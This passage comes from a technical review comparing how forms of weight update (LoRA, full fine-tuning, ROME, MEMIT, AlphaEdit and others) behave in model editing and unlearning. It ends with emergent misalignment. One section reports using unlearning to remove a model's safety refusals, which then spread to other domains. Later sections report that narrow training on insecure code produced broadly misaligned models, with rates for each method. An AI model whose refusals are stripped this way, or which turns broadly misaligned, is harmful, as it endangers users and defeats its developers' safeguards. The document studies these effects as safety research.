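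On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers, seems to shrink the differences between forms of update, at least in short runs. The choice between supervised and on-policy training matters more than the form of the update. On Qwen mathematics, moving from supervised training to GRPO raised the general score by 14.5 points for full fine-tuning and 9.1 for LoRA, while changing the form within GRPO moved it by less than one point. LoRA is still a reasonable precaution in longer runs, given Verma's result and the factuality scores from RLHF. None of these comparisons tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so it is unknown whether LoRA would still help after such tuning.

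## What does model editing show about limiting the update?

Many model-editing methods compute the update with a formula instead of a long training run. Researchers can therefore remove one restriction without changing the rest of the method, which is much harder in ordinary fine-tuning. They have tried limiting which inputs an edit affects, how large it is, and which weights it changes.

### An edit as a least-squares problem

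The methods in this section mostly edit the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, which turns a key k into a value v. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit as two steps. Suppose the edit inserts the false claim that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. The key is the vector the model computes at the last token of "Malaysia". In the first step, gradient descent finds a new value v_new that would make the model answer "Singapore", without changing any weights. In the second step, a formula changes W so that it returns v_new for this key.

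Many matrices would do that. ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, picks the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least on average. The solution is

ΔW = (v_new − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C is the average of xxᵀ over keys x from ordinary text. This update has rank one. It adds a multiple of the same vector, v_new − Wk, to the output for every input. For k the multiple is exactly 1, and for another input p it is (C⁻¹k)ᵀp / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which is the share of the edit that leaks onto p. The matrix C is large in the directions that ordinary keys use, so C⁻¹ turns the update away from them.

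Suppose the edit key is (1, 0) and p = (0.6, 0.8) is a key that the edit should not affect. If C = I, meaning every direction is equally common, 60 percent of the edit also applies to p. If C = ppᵀ + 0.1I, meaning p is common, the update responds to inputs along (1, −0.65) instead of (1, 0), and only about 8 percent of the edit applies to p. The second update does less damage even though its norm is 19 percent larger. A cap at the size of the first update would rule out the second, because the first is the only complete edit within that cap.

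The protection extends only to inputs like those in C. The second update changes the output for (0, 1) by 65 percent of the edit, in the opposite direction, while the first does not change it. For (0.6, −0.8), the unintended change rises from 60 percent of the edit with the first update to 112 percent with the second.

### Batches and projections

MEMIT, ROME's successor, inserts many facts at once and replaces the exact constraint with a trade-off. It minimizes

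‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖².

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, R holds the output changes required to store those facts, and K₀ holds keys from ordinary text. For a single fact, the result is a slightly smaller version of ROME's update, and the difference disappears as λ approaches zero.

AlphaEdit (2024) replaces the penalty on K₀ with a projection. It multiplies the update by a matrix P that removes the directions ordinary keys use, so in theory the edit doesn't change the outputs for those keys. It also penalizes the overall size of the update and any change to the outputs for earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats all three methods as versions of one objective, which reduces to ROME when the weight on the new facts is infinite and to AlphaEdit when the weight on the old facts is infinite.

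In the example, projecting out p gives an update along (1, −0.75) that has no effect on p. But the projection keeps only 64 percent of the key's squared length, and with a size penalty of strength λ the edit reaches 0.64/(0.64 + λ) of its target, or 86 percent for λ = 0.1. If the key had resembled p so closely that the projection kept only 1 percent, the edit would have reached 9 percent of its target at the same λ. A projection can therefore block an edit whose key closely resembles a protected one.

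### What happens after many edits

Single edits are a mild test, so Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues' *LOKI* (2026) is useful because it applied up to 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one after another. In the table, the first number is the score on the edited facts and the second is the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, both out of 100. AdaLoRA is a LoRA variant that redistributes rank among the matrices during training.

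| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 / 95 | 87 / 80 | 84 / 42 | 83 / 11 |
| AdaLoRA | 100 / 82 | 83 / 57 | 54 / 44 | 36 / 26 |
| ROME | 99 / 96 | 61 / 41 | 8 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| MEMIT | 99 / 98 | 68 / 73 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 / 99 | 92 / 98 | 90 / 94 | 76 / 65 |

(AlphaEdit's score on reworded prompts after 1,000 edits is 88, higher than its 76 on the original ones, so the paper may have swapped the two.)

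ROME and MEMIT preserved unrelated answers slightly better than fine-tuning after one edit, but after 100 edits they had wrecked the model. Every ROME edit has rank one, so limiting the rank of each update gives little protection over a long sequence, where the sum of 1,000 such updates can have rank 1,000.

Neither fine-tuning nor AdaLoRA is consistently better. After ten edits to Llama, AdaLoRA had learned slightly less than fine-tuning and caused more disturbance. On Mistral-7B, AdaLoRA did better on both measures, scoring 91 for learning and 62 for limiting disturbance, while fine-tuning scored 82 and 22.

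Gupta and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and measured how the weights changed. The norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold under MEMIT and roughly doubled under AlphaEdit. A transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers, so a layer with much larger outputs outweighs the others. One edited layer produced about 1 percent of the total norm before editing, 7 percent after AlphaEdit, and almost 40 percent after MEMIT. The five edited layers together reached 85 percent under MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and argue that it makes the edits succeed but harms the model's other abilities.

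They tested the idea by modifying MEMIT to penalize larger changes. With the penalty, the share of edited prompts on which the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one after 10,000 edits rose from 49.7 to 85.7 percent, and the Neighborhood Score rose from 51.3 to 58.5. A broken model that ranks the two answers at random scores about 50 on both measures. The penalty helped AlphaEdit much less.

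Some of the damage that appears to come from the form of the update actually comes from raising the probability of each new fact too far. AlphaEdit's first step raised that probability to 75 percent on average, compared with 49 percent for facts the original model had already learned. Gupta and colleagues stopped this step as soon as the new answer became the most likely one. This raised AlphaEdit's edit score after 10,000 edits from 72.7 to 88.4 and its Neighborhood Score from 52.9 to 56.5.

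### Why the weights keep growing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the growth to a feedback loop. With C = I, one edit changes the squared norm of W to

‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²,

where v_old = Wk. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Gradient descent builds the new value by adding a correction to the old one, and old values get longer as W grows, so later edits write longer values still. If this relationship holds steady, the norm grows exponentially. The measured norms under MEMIT did so approximately.

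A limit on each step slows this loop but doesn't stop it, much as PPO's clipping still allows a large change over many steps. *Norm Anchors* instead rescales every new value to a fixed length, measured beforehand from trial edits on the original model. With this change, MEMIT's editing performance collapsed after 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit's had previously collapsed after 4,000 edits, but with rescaling it had still not collapsed after 21,000.

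The rescaling didn't work by weakening the edits, since on 1,000 separate single edits it left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by 1 point. Controlling the norm kept the model working, but many nearby facts still changed. After 20,877 edits, Llama-3-8B preferred the true answer on 60.4 percent of neighboring prompts, down from 89.8 percent before editing.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* offers a cleaner test of what accumulates. MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in one batch without ruining the model, but fails when it inserts them one by one. Liu and colleagues derived a sequential update that, after each new fact, produces the same matrix MEMIT would have computed from the original weights if all the facts so far had arrived in one batch. The update keeps running sums, so it doesn't need to store the earlier facts.

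Their analysis bounds how fast the weights can grow. The bound rises linearly with the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, rises logarithmically if it penalizes changes to them, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent version. These bounds assume that keys and required changes stay limited in size, but the feedback loop can break that assumption.

The experiments followed the same order. With the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B produced 91.3 percent of the edited facts after 10,000 single edits. Between edit 1,000 and edit 10,000, its MMLU score fell from 72.5 to 70.5, and the norm of the layer that grew most rose by a quarter. Trimming each update after computing it, for example by deleting its smallest entries, postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The batch-equivalent runs still added facts one at a time, so their stability came from controlling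 the total change rather than from making each step small.

### Why does AlphaEdit work?

AlphaEdit outlasts MEMIT by a wide margin, and the obvious explanation is its projection. Two studies from 2026 question this.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that ordinary keys usually span every direction to some extent, so an exact projection would forbid all edits. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions with singular values below a threshold, such as 0.02, as unused, but this means it no longer guarantees that outputs for ordinary keys stay the same. *BetaEdit* measured the change in these outputs over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B. The theory predicts zero, but the change kept growing and was often larger than under MEMIT.

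Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that the projection matrix was almost the identity and, at the default threshold, removed only a few dozen directions. Disabling it barely changed the scores for edited facts, reworded prompts and neighboring facts over most of the range of size-penalty strengths they tried. Changing the strength of the size penalty had a far larger effect. At a strength of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude and the edits failed, whereas at 0.001 and above the updates stayed bounded.

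Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's robustness comes mainly from the size penalty. That seems right for collapse, but their tables also contain evidence that the projection has an effect. All three versions below use a penalty strength of 0.001 and the same protection for earlier edits.

| Version | Edited facts | Reworded prompts | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalty only | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
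| Size penalty and projection (AlphaEdit) | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 |
| Penalty weighted by importance (FisherEdit) | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

The projection seems to protect another 2.7 percent of neighboring facts with almost no harm to the edits. These results come from single runs, but in a separate test with three seeds, AlphaEdit's score on neighboring facts had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

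When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions, neighboring facts were better preserved, but success on edited facts and reworded prompts fell sharply. The two-dimensional example predicts this drop, because some of the removed directions carry information that the edit needs.

Protecting earlier edits may matter more than the projection or the size penalty. BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection and restores MEMIT's penalty on ordinary keys to limit the leak. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to cover earlier edits. After 2,000 edits without any protection for earlier ones, Llama-3-8B produced none of the new facts and scored 10 on MMLU. With protection, it produced 95.6 percent of them and scored 59.8.

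Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for why protecting edited facts also preserves general abilities. They show that the protection makes new updates overlap less with old ones, so the sum of the updates stays smaller. When they replaced the earlier keys with random ones, the weights grew somewhat more slowly than without protection, but the edits worked less well. The explanation assumes that the edits don't conflict. When the editor took its key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", many edits shared nearly the same key, and the model broke within 2,000 edits despite the protection.

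The ablations at 10,000 edits show that BetaEdit needs both of its additions. Each cell gives the percentage of edited facts the model produced, followed by its MMLU score.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on the leak | 0 / 10.0 | 82.2 / 21.5 | 0 / 10.0 |
| Projection doesn't cover earlier edits | 0 / 10.0 | 81.4 / 22.3 | 0 / 10.0 |
| Complete method | 78.5 / 59.2 | 86.0 / 23.6 | 73.2 / 57.4 |

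On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, removing either part of BetaEdit made it fail. Yang and colleagues could disable AlphaEdit's projection with little effect, but the number of updates may explain the difference. Their main experiments inserted about 1,000 facts in batches of 100, or about ten weight updates, while BetaEdit's made 10,000. A leak that is negligible after ten updates can build up and do severe damage over thousands. The projections also differ, since BetaEdit's covers earlier edits and AlphaEdit's doesn't.

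LOKI provides further evidence that a projection can help if it excludes enough directions. It confines each update to input directions that the weight matrix itself ignores. In Llama-3-8B, that excludes 4,096 of 14,336 directions, far more than AlphaEdit's few dozen. Eskandar and colleagues compared 1,000 edits with and without this projection, using the same layers as AlphaEdit and none of LOKI's other additions. The projection raised the score for unrelated answers from 20 to 85 and the score on edited facts from 66 to 78.

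The theory behind LOKI is weaker than this result. Under its theorem, the matrix maps to zero every direction absent from its training inputs. It may also map to zero some directions that were present in those inputs, so the projection doesn't guarantee that old outputs stay the same.

### Important weights and sensitive directions

A size penalty treats all weights alike. FisherEdit replaces it with

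λ Σ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Yang and colleagues computed F once from 1,000 MMLU questions, by averaging the squared gradient of the loss for each weight. Changes to important weights then cost more.

This raised the score on neighboring facts to 75.7, from 72.2 with the uniform penalty. Replacing F with random values lowered the scores on both edited facts and reworded prompts, so uneven weighting alone doesn't explain the gain. Resetting the most important 1 percent of the entries to the median removed nearly half of the gain. The specific values in F therefore seem to matter, at least in these single runs.

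FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is much smaller. With three seeds and AlphaEdit's default settings, FisherEdit scored 73.9 on neighboring facts and AlphaEdit scored 73.8, so their side effects were nearly the same by this measure. FisherEdit's edits carried over better to reworded prompts (92.7 against 90.2).

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the update by curvature, which measures how quickly the loss on reference text rises as the weights move in a given direction. It trains on the new facts by gradient descent and removes the high-curvature part of every gradient. This is looser than AlphaEdit's rule. An update that leaves a layer's output unchanged on the reference text can't affect the loss on that text, but some updates that do change the output barely affect the loss either, because later layers respond little to the change. Ikram and colleagues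 prove that, within one layer, exact curvature limits allow every update that an exact version of AlphaEdit allows, and possibly more.

They inserted 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a judge model assess the edited model's answers. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked, with and without a question-answering context, and scores on three tests of abilities the model had before editing. IFEval tests instruction following.

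| Method | Edits, with context | Edits, without | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning, one selected layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 18.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
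| CrispEdit, all edits together | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit, in sequence | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 |

The sequential version of CrispEdit is the fairer comparison with AlphaEdit. The two did about equally well on edits with context, and CrispEdit did better without it. But AlphaEdit lost 17 to 28 points on the three old abilities, while CrispEdit lost almost nothing. Learning less can't explain why CrispEdit lost so little. LoRA also preserved the old abilities, but it learned so few of the facts that its result isn't very informative.

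Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer preserved the old abilities without any projection and matched AlphaEdit on edits with context, which weakens the case for the more elaborate methods. But it did much worse on edits without context, and its performance dropped considerably at 10,000 edits. Ikram and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a single layer.

Their most direct comparison of what to protect uses a small image classifier. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing, removing protected directions from each gradient. They varied the number of protected directions to trace the trade-off between the two tasks. Protecting high-curvature directions gave a better trade-off than protecting the directions that the digits' activations used. Exact curvature takes too much computation for a language model, but CrispEdit's approximation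 came reasonably close to it in this experiment.

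## What does unlearning show about limiting the update?

Unlearning is fine-tuning that removes something a model knows, such as private data or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. Its most common objective keeps improving as the model changes more, with no natural limit, so unlearning is a hard test of methods that limit the update.

### An objective with no stopping point

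The developer supplies a forget set, which holds the data to remove, and a retain set, which holds data the model should still handle well. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, write the usual goal as minimizing

L_forget + L_retain.

In the simplest version, called gradient difference, L_retain is the ordinary loss −log p on the retain set. L_forget is the same loss on the forget set with its sign flipped, so training raises the ordinary loss on that set. Dropping the retain term gives plain gradient ascent.

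Ordinary training slows down by itself because the loss changes with the correct token's score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This rate shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent on the loss instead pushes p toward 0, where the rate approaches 1, so the push never weakens (*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, 2026). The loss also has no maximum to reach, because −log p has no upper limit (*Unlearners Can Lie*, 2026).

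Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the wrong one's logit is higher than the right one's by m. The loss on the right token is then ln(1 + eᵐ). At m = 0, the right token has a probability of 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. At m = 10, the probability is 0.005 percent and the loss is 10, so the model has effectively forgotten the token. Raising m to 20 makes no difference that a user would notice, but it adds another 10 to the loss.

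The scores come from multiplying the output layer's weights W by an incoming vector a, so they can grow without limit only if W or a does. If a grows, the gradient for W grows too, because its size is proportional to the size of a. A theorem published in September 2025 formalizes this for a plain multilayer network. If ascent drives the loss to infinity, the weights or the gradients of the last layer grow without limit. Under further assumptions, the gradients of earlier layers do as well.

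The theorem doesn't strictly cover every LoRA run. A transformer usually normalizes the vector that reaches the output layer, so if LoRA leaves that layer frozen, the scores are limited. But the limit is probably far above the point where the model has forgotten the data, and the inner weights can still grow. Low rank doesn't prevent this growth, because it doesn't limit the update's size. In the paper that proves the theorem, running gradient difference with rank-4 LoRA on Phi-1.5, a small language model, raised the gradient norm to about 100,000 within 1,000 steps.

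The retain term can stop the growth only if more forgetting would harm the retain set. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* finds that plain ascent reduced the model's general usefulness to zero, but a retain term can hold training at a balance point. No such balance exists if some change to the model raises the loss on the forget set without affecting the retained examples.

### Capping the adapter

The same researchers proposed bounding the adapter. They replace LoRA's product BA with

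ΔW = sin(ωBA),

where the sine acts on each entry separately and ω is usually 100. However large A and B become, every entry of the update stays between −1 and 1. They also tested tanh, which has the same limits.

Besides capping the update, the sine can raise its rank. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, but taking the sine of each entry gives a matrix with rows (0.84, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.76), which has rank 2. The factor ω also speeds up early learning, because with ω = 100, sin(ωx) is close to 100x when x is tiny. The cap is also very loose. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix with typical entries of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82, while the formula would allow an update with a norm of 4,096.

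The main test was TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. The table shows results for Phi-1.5 with a forget set that covers 10 percent of the authors. Overlap is the similarity between the model's answers and the true ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with one that never saw the forget set, so a high value means the test found no clear difference.

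| Version | Forget quality | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning, gradient difference | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| LoRA, gradient difference | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Tanh adapter, gradient difference | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Sine adapter, gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
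| LoRA, maximum entropy | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

With gradient difference, ordinary LoRA damaged the retained answers far more than the ones it was supposed to remove. The sine adapter removed the intended answers and left the rest almost unchanged. Its forget quality of 0.94 was probably lucky, since five repeated runs averaged 0.72, but even 0.72 means the test could not distinguish the model from one that never saw the data.

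The run in the last row weakens the case for capping the weights. It used ordinary LoRA but trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. This objective has a minimum, which the model reaches when its distribution is uniform. With this objective, LoRA did about as well as the sine adapter, so the damage in the LoRA gradient-difference run came largely from the objective.

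*BLADE* (2026) takes a similar approach with ordinary LoRA. It trains the model to spread its predictions more evenly, as measured by their entropy, and the gradient becomes exactly zero once the entropy passes a threshold.

The results on two other benchmarks are less uniform. TDEC tests whether an attacker can extract memorized text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, the sine adapter cut the extraction score from 67.6 to 0.3, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error on general text, stayed near its original 11.5, at 10.9 in one table and 12.1 in another. Ordinary LoRA cut the extraction score to 1.7, but perplexity rose to 31.8. On MUSE, used here to test the removal of BBC news articles from Llama 2-7B, the sine adapter lowered the score for knowledge of the forget set from 63.9 to 5.2, but the score for knowledge the model should retain also fell, from 55.2 to 42.1. Ordinary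 LoRA removed less of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest, with scores of 17.0 and 50.9.

Swapping the sine for other functions gives a rough test of the cap's effect. On TOFU, utility was only 0.02 with ReLU, which has no upper limit, compared with 0.35 when the weights were clipped at ±1.5, 0.48 with tanh and 0.52 with sine. ReLU usually raises the rank too, so a higher rank alone doesn't prevent collapse. But ReLU also can't produce negative entries, which may have hurt its utility. The cap may explain why the model kept its utility, but it can't explain why sine forgot much more accurately than tanh, which has the same cap. Forget quality in this test was 0.94 with sine and 0.02 with tanh.

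### LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same task

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, ran the same unlearning with full fine-tuning and with rank-32 LoRA. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, to forget facts about 250 real people, places and works. They used four objectives: gradient ascent, DPO with false answers preferred to true ones, training on refusals such as "I don't know", and negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO lowers the probability of the true answer relative to the original model, and its gradient shrinks as that probability falls.

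They trained and tested each version with text or with images. Across all combinations, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the forget set by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than LoRA did, and accuracy on the retain set by 5.3 to 9.1 points more. The table gives the percentages when both training and testing used text.

| Objective | Full: forget set | Full: retain set | LoRA: forget set | LoRA: retain set |
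|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 77.1 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 73.8 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 75.4 |

LoRA kept more either because it was more selective or because it forgot less. Selectivity seems the better explanation, since LoRA lost fewer points on the retained data for each point lost on the forgotten data in 15 of the 16 comparisons. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) defines a similar ratio using perplexity, where 0 means perfectly selective forgetting and 1 means equal damage everywhere.

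But such ratios can still make the method that forgets less look better. With NPO, full fine-tuning lost 14.9 retained points and LoRA lost 8.5. If full fine-tuning's losses had grown in proportion to its forgetting, it would have lost about 9.8 points by the time it had forgotten as much as LoRA. That would shrink the gap from 6.4 points to 1.3, and smaller early losses would shrink it further or reverse it. Each run has only one end point, so the results don't show which method loses less at equal forgetting. Liu and colleagues also credit LoRA with preserving general abilities better, but they report those tests only for LoRA.

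The choice of objective had a clearer effect. In all eight comparisons, with both full and low-rank updates, models trained with NPO forgot more of the target material than those trained with gradient ascent and retained more of their other knowledge.

The TDEC results include runs with more similar forgetting, and in these LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning, the opposite of the earlier result. Across two objectives and three sizes of GPT-Neo model, every run ended with an extraction score of 2.2 or below, but perplexity was higher with LoRA in all six comparisons. With gradient difference on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, full fine-tuning ended at an extraction score of 2.2 and a perplexity of 10.8 after 12.8 passes through the data, while LoRA ended at 1.7 and 31.8 after 19.3 passes. LoRA may therefore seem less damaging when both methods train for the same time,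 but lose that advantage when it has to continue until the model has forgotten the data. The models and tasks differ too much between the two sets of runs to confirm this, and poorly chosen learning rates could have caused the damage in either.

Forgetting may also last longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that full fine-tuning often makes weight changes so small that they disappear when a developer rounds the weights to save memory. LoRA concentrates the change in fewer directions, so more of it should remain after rounding.

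### A collapse under full fine-tuning

Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme contrast in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*. They taught the image-and-text model LLaVA-OneVision about 1,000 fictitious people, then made it forget 5 percent of them (the forget set). IDK tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know" about the forget set while practicing normal answers on a small retain set. Their own method, SMFA, trains a similar update and then deletes the entries that strongly conflict with an update trained only on retained examples. The table gives the overlap with the correct answers.

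| Version | Text facts: forget | Text facts: retain | Image facts: forget | Image facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| IDK tuning, full | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| IDK tuning, LoRA | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| SMFA, full | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| SMFA, LoRA | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Under full fine-tuning, IDK tuning brought scores close to zero on both the facts to be retained and the facts to be forgotten. Under LoRA, the model kept most of both. The model may have learned to refuse every question under full fine-tuning, since always answering "I don't know" would also give scores close to zero. With SMFA, the gap between retained and forgotten facts was larger under full fine-tuning for text (0.46, against 0.24 for LoRA) but larger under LoRA for images (0.16, against 0.06 for full fine-tuning).

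Another of their experiments gives better evidence that LoRA was more selective. It used LoRA and a more varied set of refusals to remove 10 percent of the people, without deleting any conflicting entries. The overlap on forgotten text facts fell to 0.004, lower than in the collapsed full run, but the overlap on retained text facts was still 0.49. So LoRA could erase the target completely without losing everything else. But the two runs used different data, and Zeng and colleagues don't report the learning rates, so an excessive rate could have caused the full run to collapse.

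### Unlearning refusals

Unlearning can also make a model stop refusing certain requests. For example, a security company might want a model that answers questions about cyberattacks but still refuses other dangerous requests. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They applied NPO to a model's own refusals in one domain, then measured how often it refused in seven domains.

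Removing refusals about cybersecurity had limited side effects. In Mistral-7B, the refusal rate for cybersecurity fell from 67 to 6 percent and the rate for general safety fell from 94 to 64 percent, but most other domains changed little. Removing refusals about safety lowered refusal rates much more widely. The table gives refusal rates in percent, including those from a second run with refusals from the other domains added as retain data.

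| Domain | Mistral: before | After | With retain data | Qwen: before | After | With retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

After training, both models refused cybersecurity requests less often than the safety requests that the training targeted. Retain data restored many of the lost refusals, but not all. MMLU scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of selectivity because the researchers chose checkpoints partly for their small MMLU losses.

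The spread that Mushtaq and colleagues call emergent misalignment is better evidence that refusals in different domains are linked. They measured refusals, which can weaken without the broader malicious behavior that Betley and colleagues described. Mistral's internal representation of safety overlapped with its representations of all the other domains, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. This matches how far the effects of each intervention spread.

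The study didn't vary the form of the update independently. Most runs used LoRA at ranks from 128 to 512. The researchers switched to full fine-tuning only for safety in Qwen, where LoRA had made the model write refusals as code instead of complying. The loss of refusals spread widely with LoRA in Mistral and with full fine-tuning in Qwen, so LoRA at these fairly high ranks doesn't reliably contain it. Whether the loss spreads less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in the same model is unknown.

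## Does the form of the update decide whether narrow training spreads?

LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning in ordinary use, but it can cause more emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow narrow harmful training. When researchers trained one model to write insecure code, LoRA produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as full fine-tuning. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, both methods produced many misaligned answers.

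### Misalignment from small and large updates

Betley and colleagues showed with a control that insecure code alone doesn't cause emergent misalignment. They trained another model on the same code but presented the code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The misalignment rate also depends on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was 20 percent on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

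These experiments didn't vary the form of the update. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* explains that the team trained all its open models with LoRA and doesn't know exactly how OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-4o, though it assumes OpenAI uses some parameter-efficient method. The paper lists full fine-tuning and LoRA's rank among the things to test.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) answered part of this question in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Kaczér and colleagues note that this line of work produced misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-1 LoRA in a few layers. Turner's group also produced it with full fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments in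 *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, and Soligo and colleagues report in a talk on that work that every model they tested became misaligned.

Misalignment can therefore spread under either form of update. These studies don't show whether it spreads equally, because nobody had trained the same model on the same insecure code with both forms.

### The same insecure code, two methods

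Drake and Eberstadt made that comparison in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure answers from Betley and colleagues. As a control, they trained the same models on secure answers to the same requests. LoRA had rank 32 and covered all the linear layers, and both methods made one pass through the data in 750 steps.

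They then sampled 100 answers to each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The table gives the percentage of all answers that a judge model rated both coherent and misaligned, pooled over four seeds.

| Model | LoRA: insecure code | LoRA: secure code | Full: insecure code | Full: secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Base | 1.84 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

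With LoRA, training on insecure code raised the rate in the instruction-tuned model by 3.31 points over the control (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 6.28). With full fine-tuning, the increase was 0.16 points, and the interval included zero.

One of the five LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model did not produce the effect. The five runs, including a fifth seed that the pooled figures leave out, gave rates of 4.75, 5.12, 5.50, 2.88 and 0.12 percent. None of the five full fine-tuning runs exceeded 0.75 percent. If the two methods were equivalent, the four highest rates among the ten runs would all come from LoRA only about 2 percent of the time. The difference is probably real, but an experiment with only one LoRA run could easily have missed it.

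Within LoRA, a lower rank made the problem worse. These are single runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The rank-1 update acts in only one direction per matrix, yet it had the widest side effects.

### Learning rates and answers written in code

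At the same learning rate, a higher-rank adapter fits the data better, so these runs differ in fit as well as rank. Drake and Eberstadt therefore repeated the rank 1 and rank 64 runs at two more learning rates.

| Rank | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, prose only (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10.4 | 15.8 | 0.198 |
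| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 | 19.6 | 0.179 |
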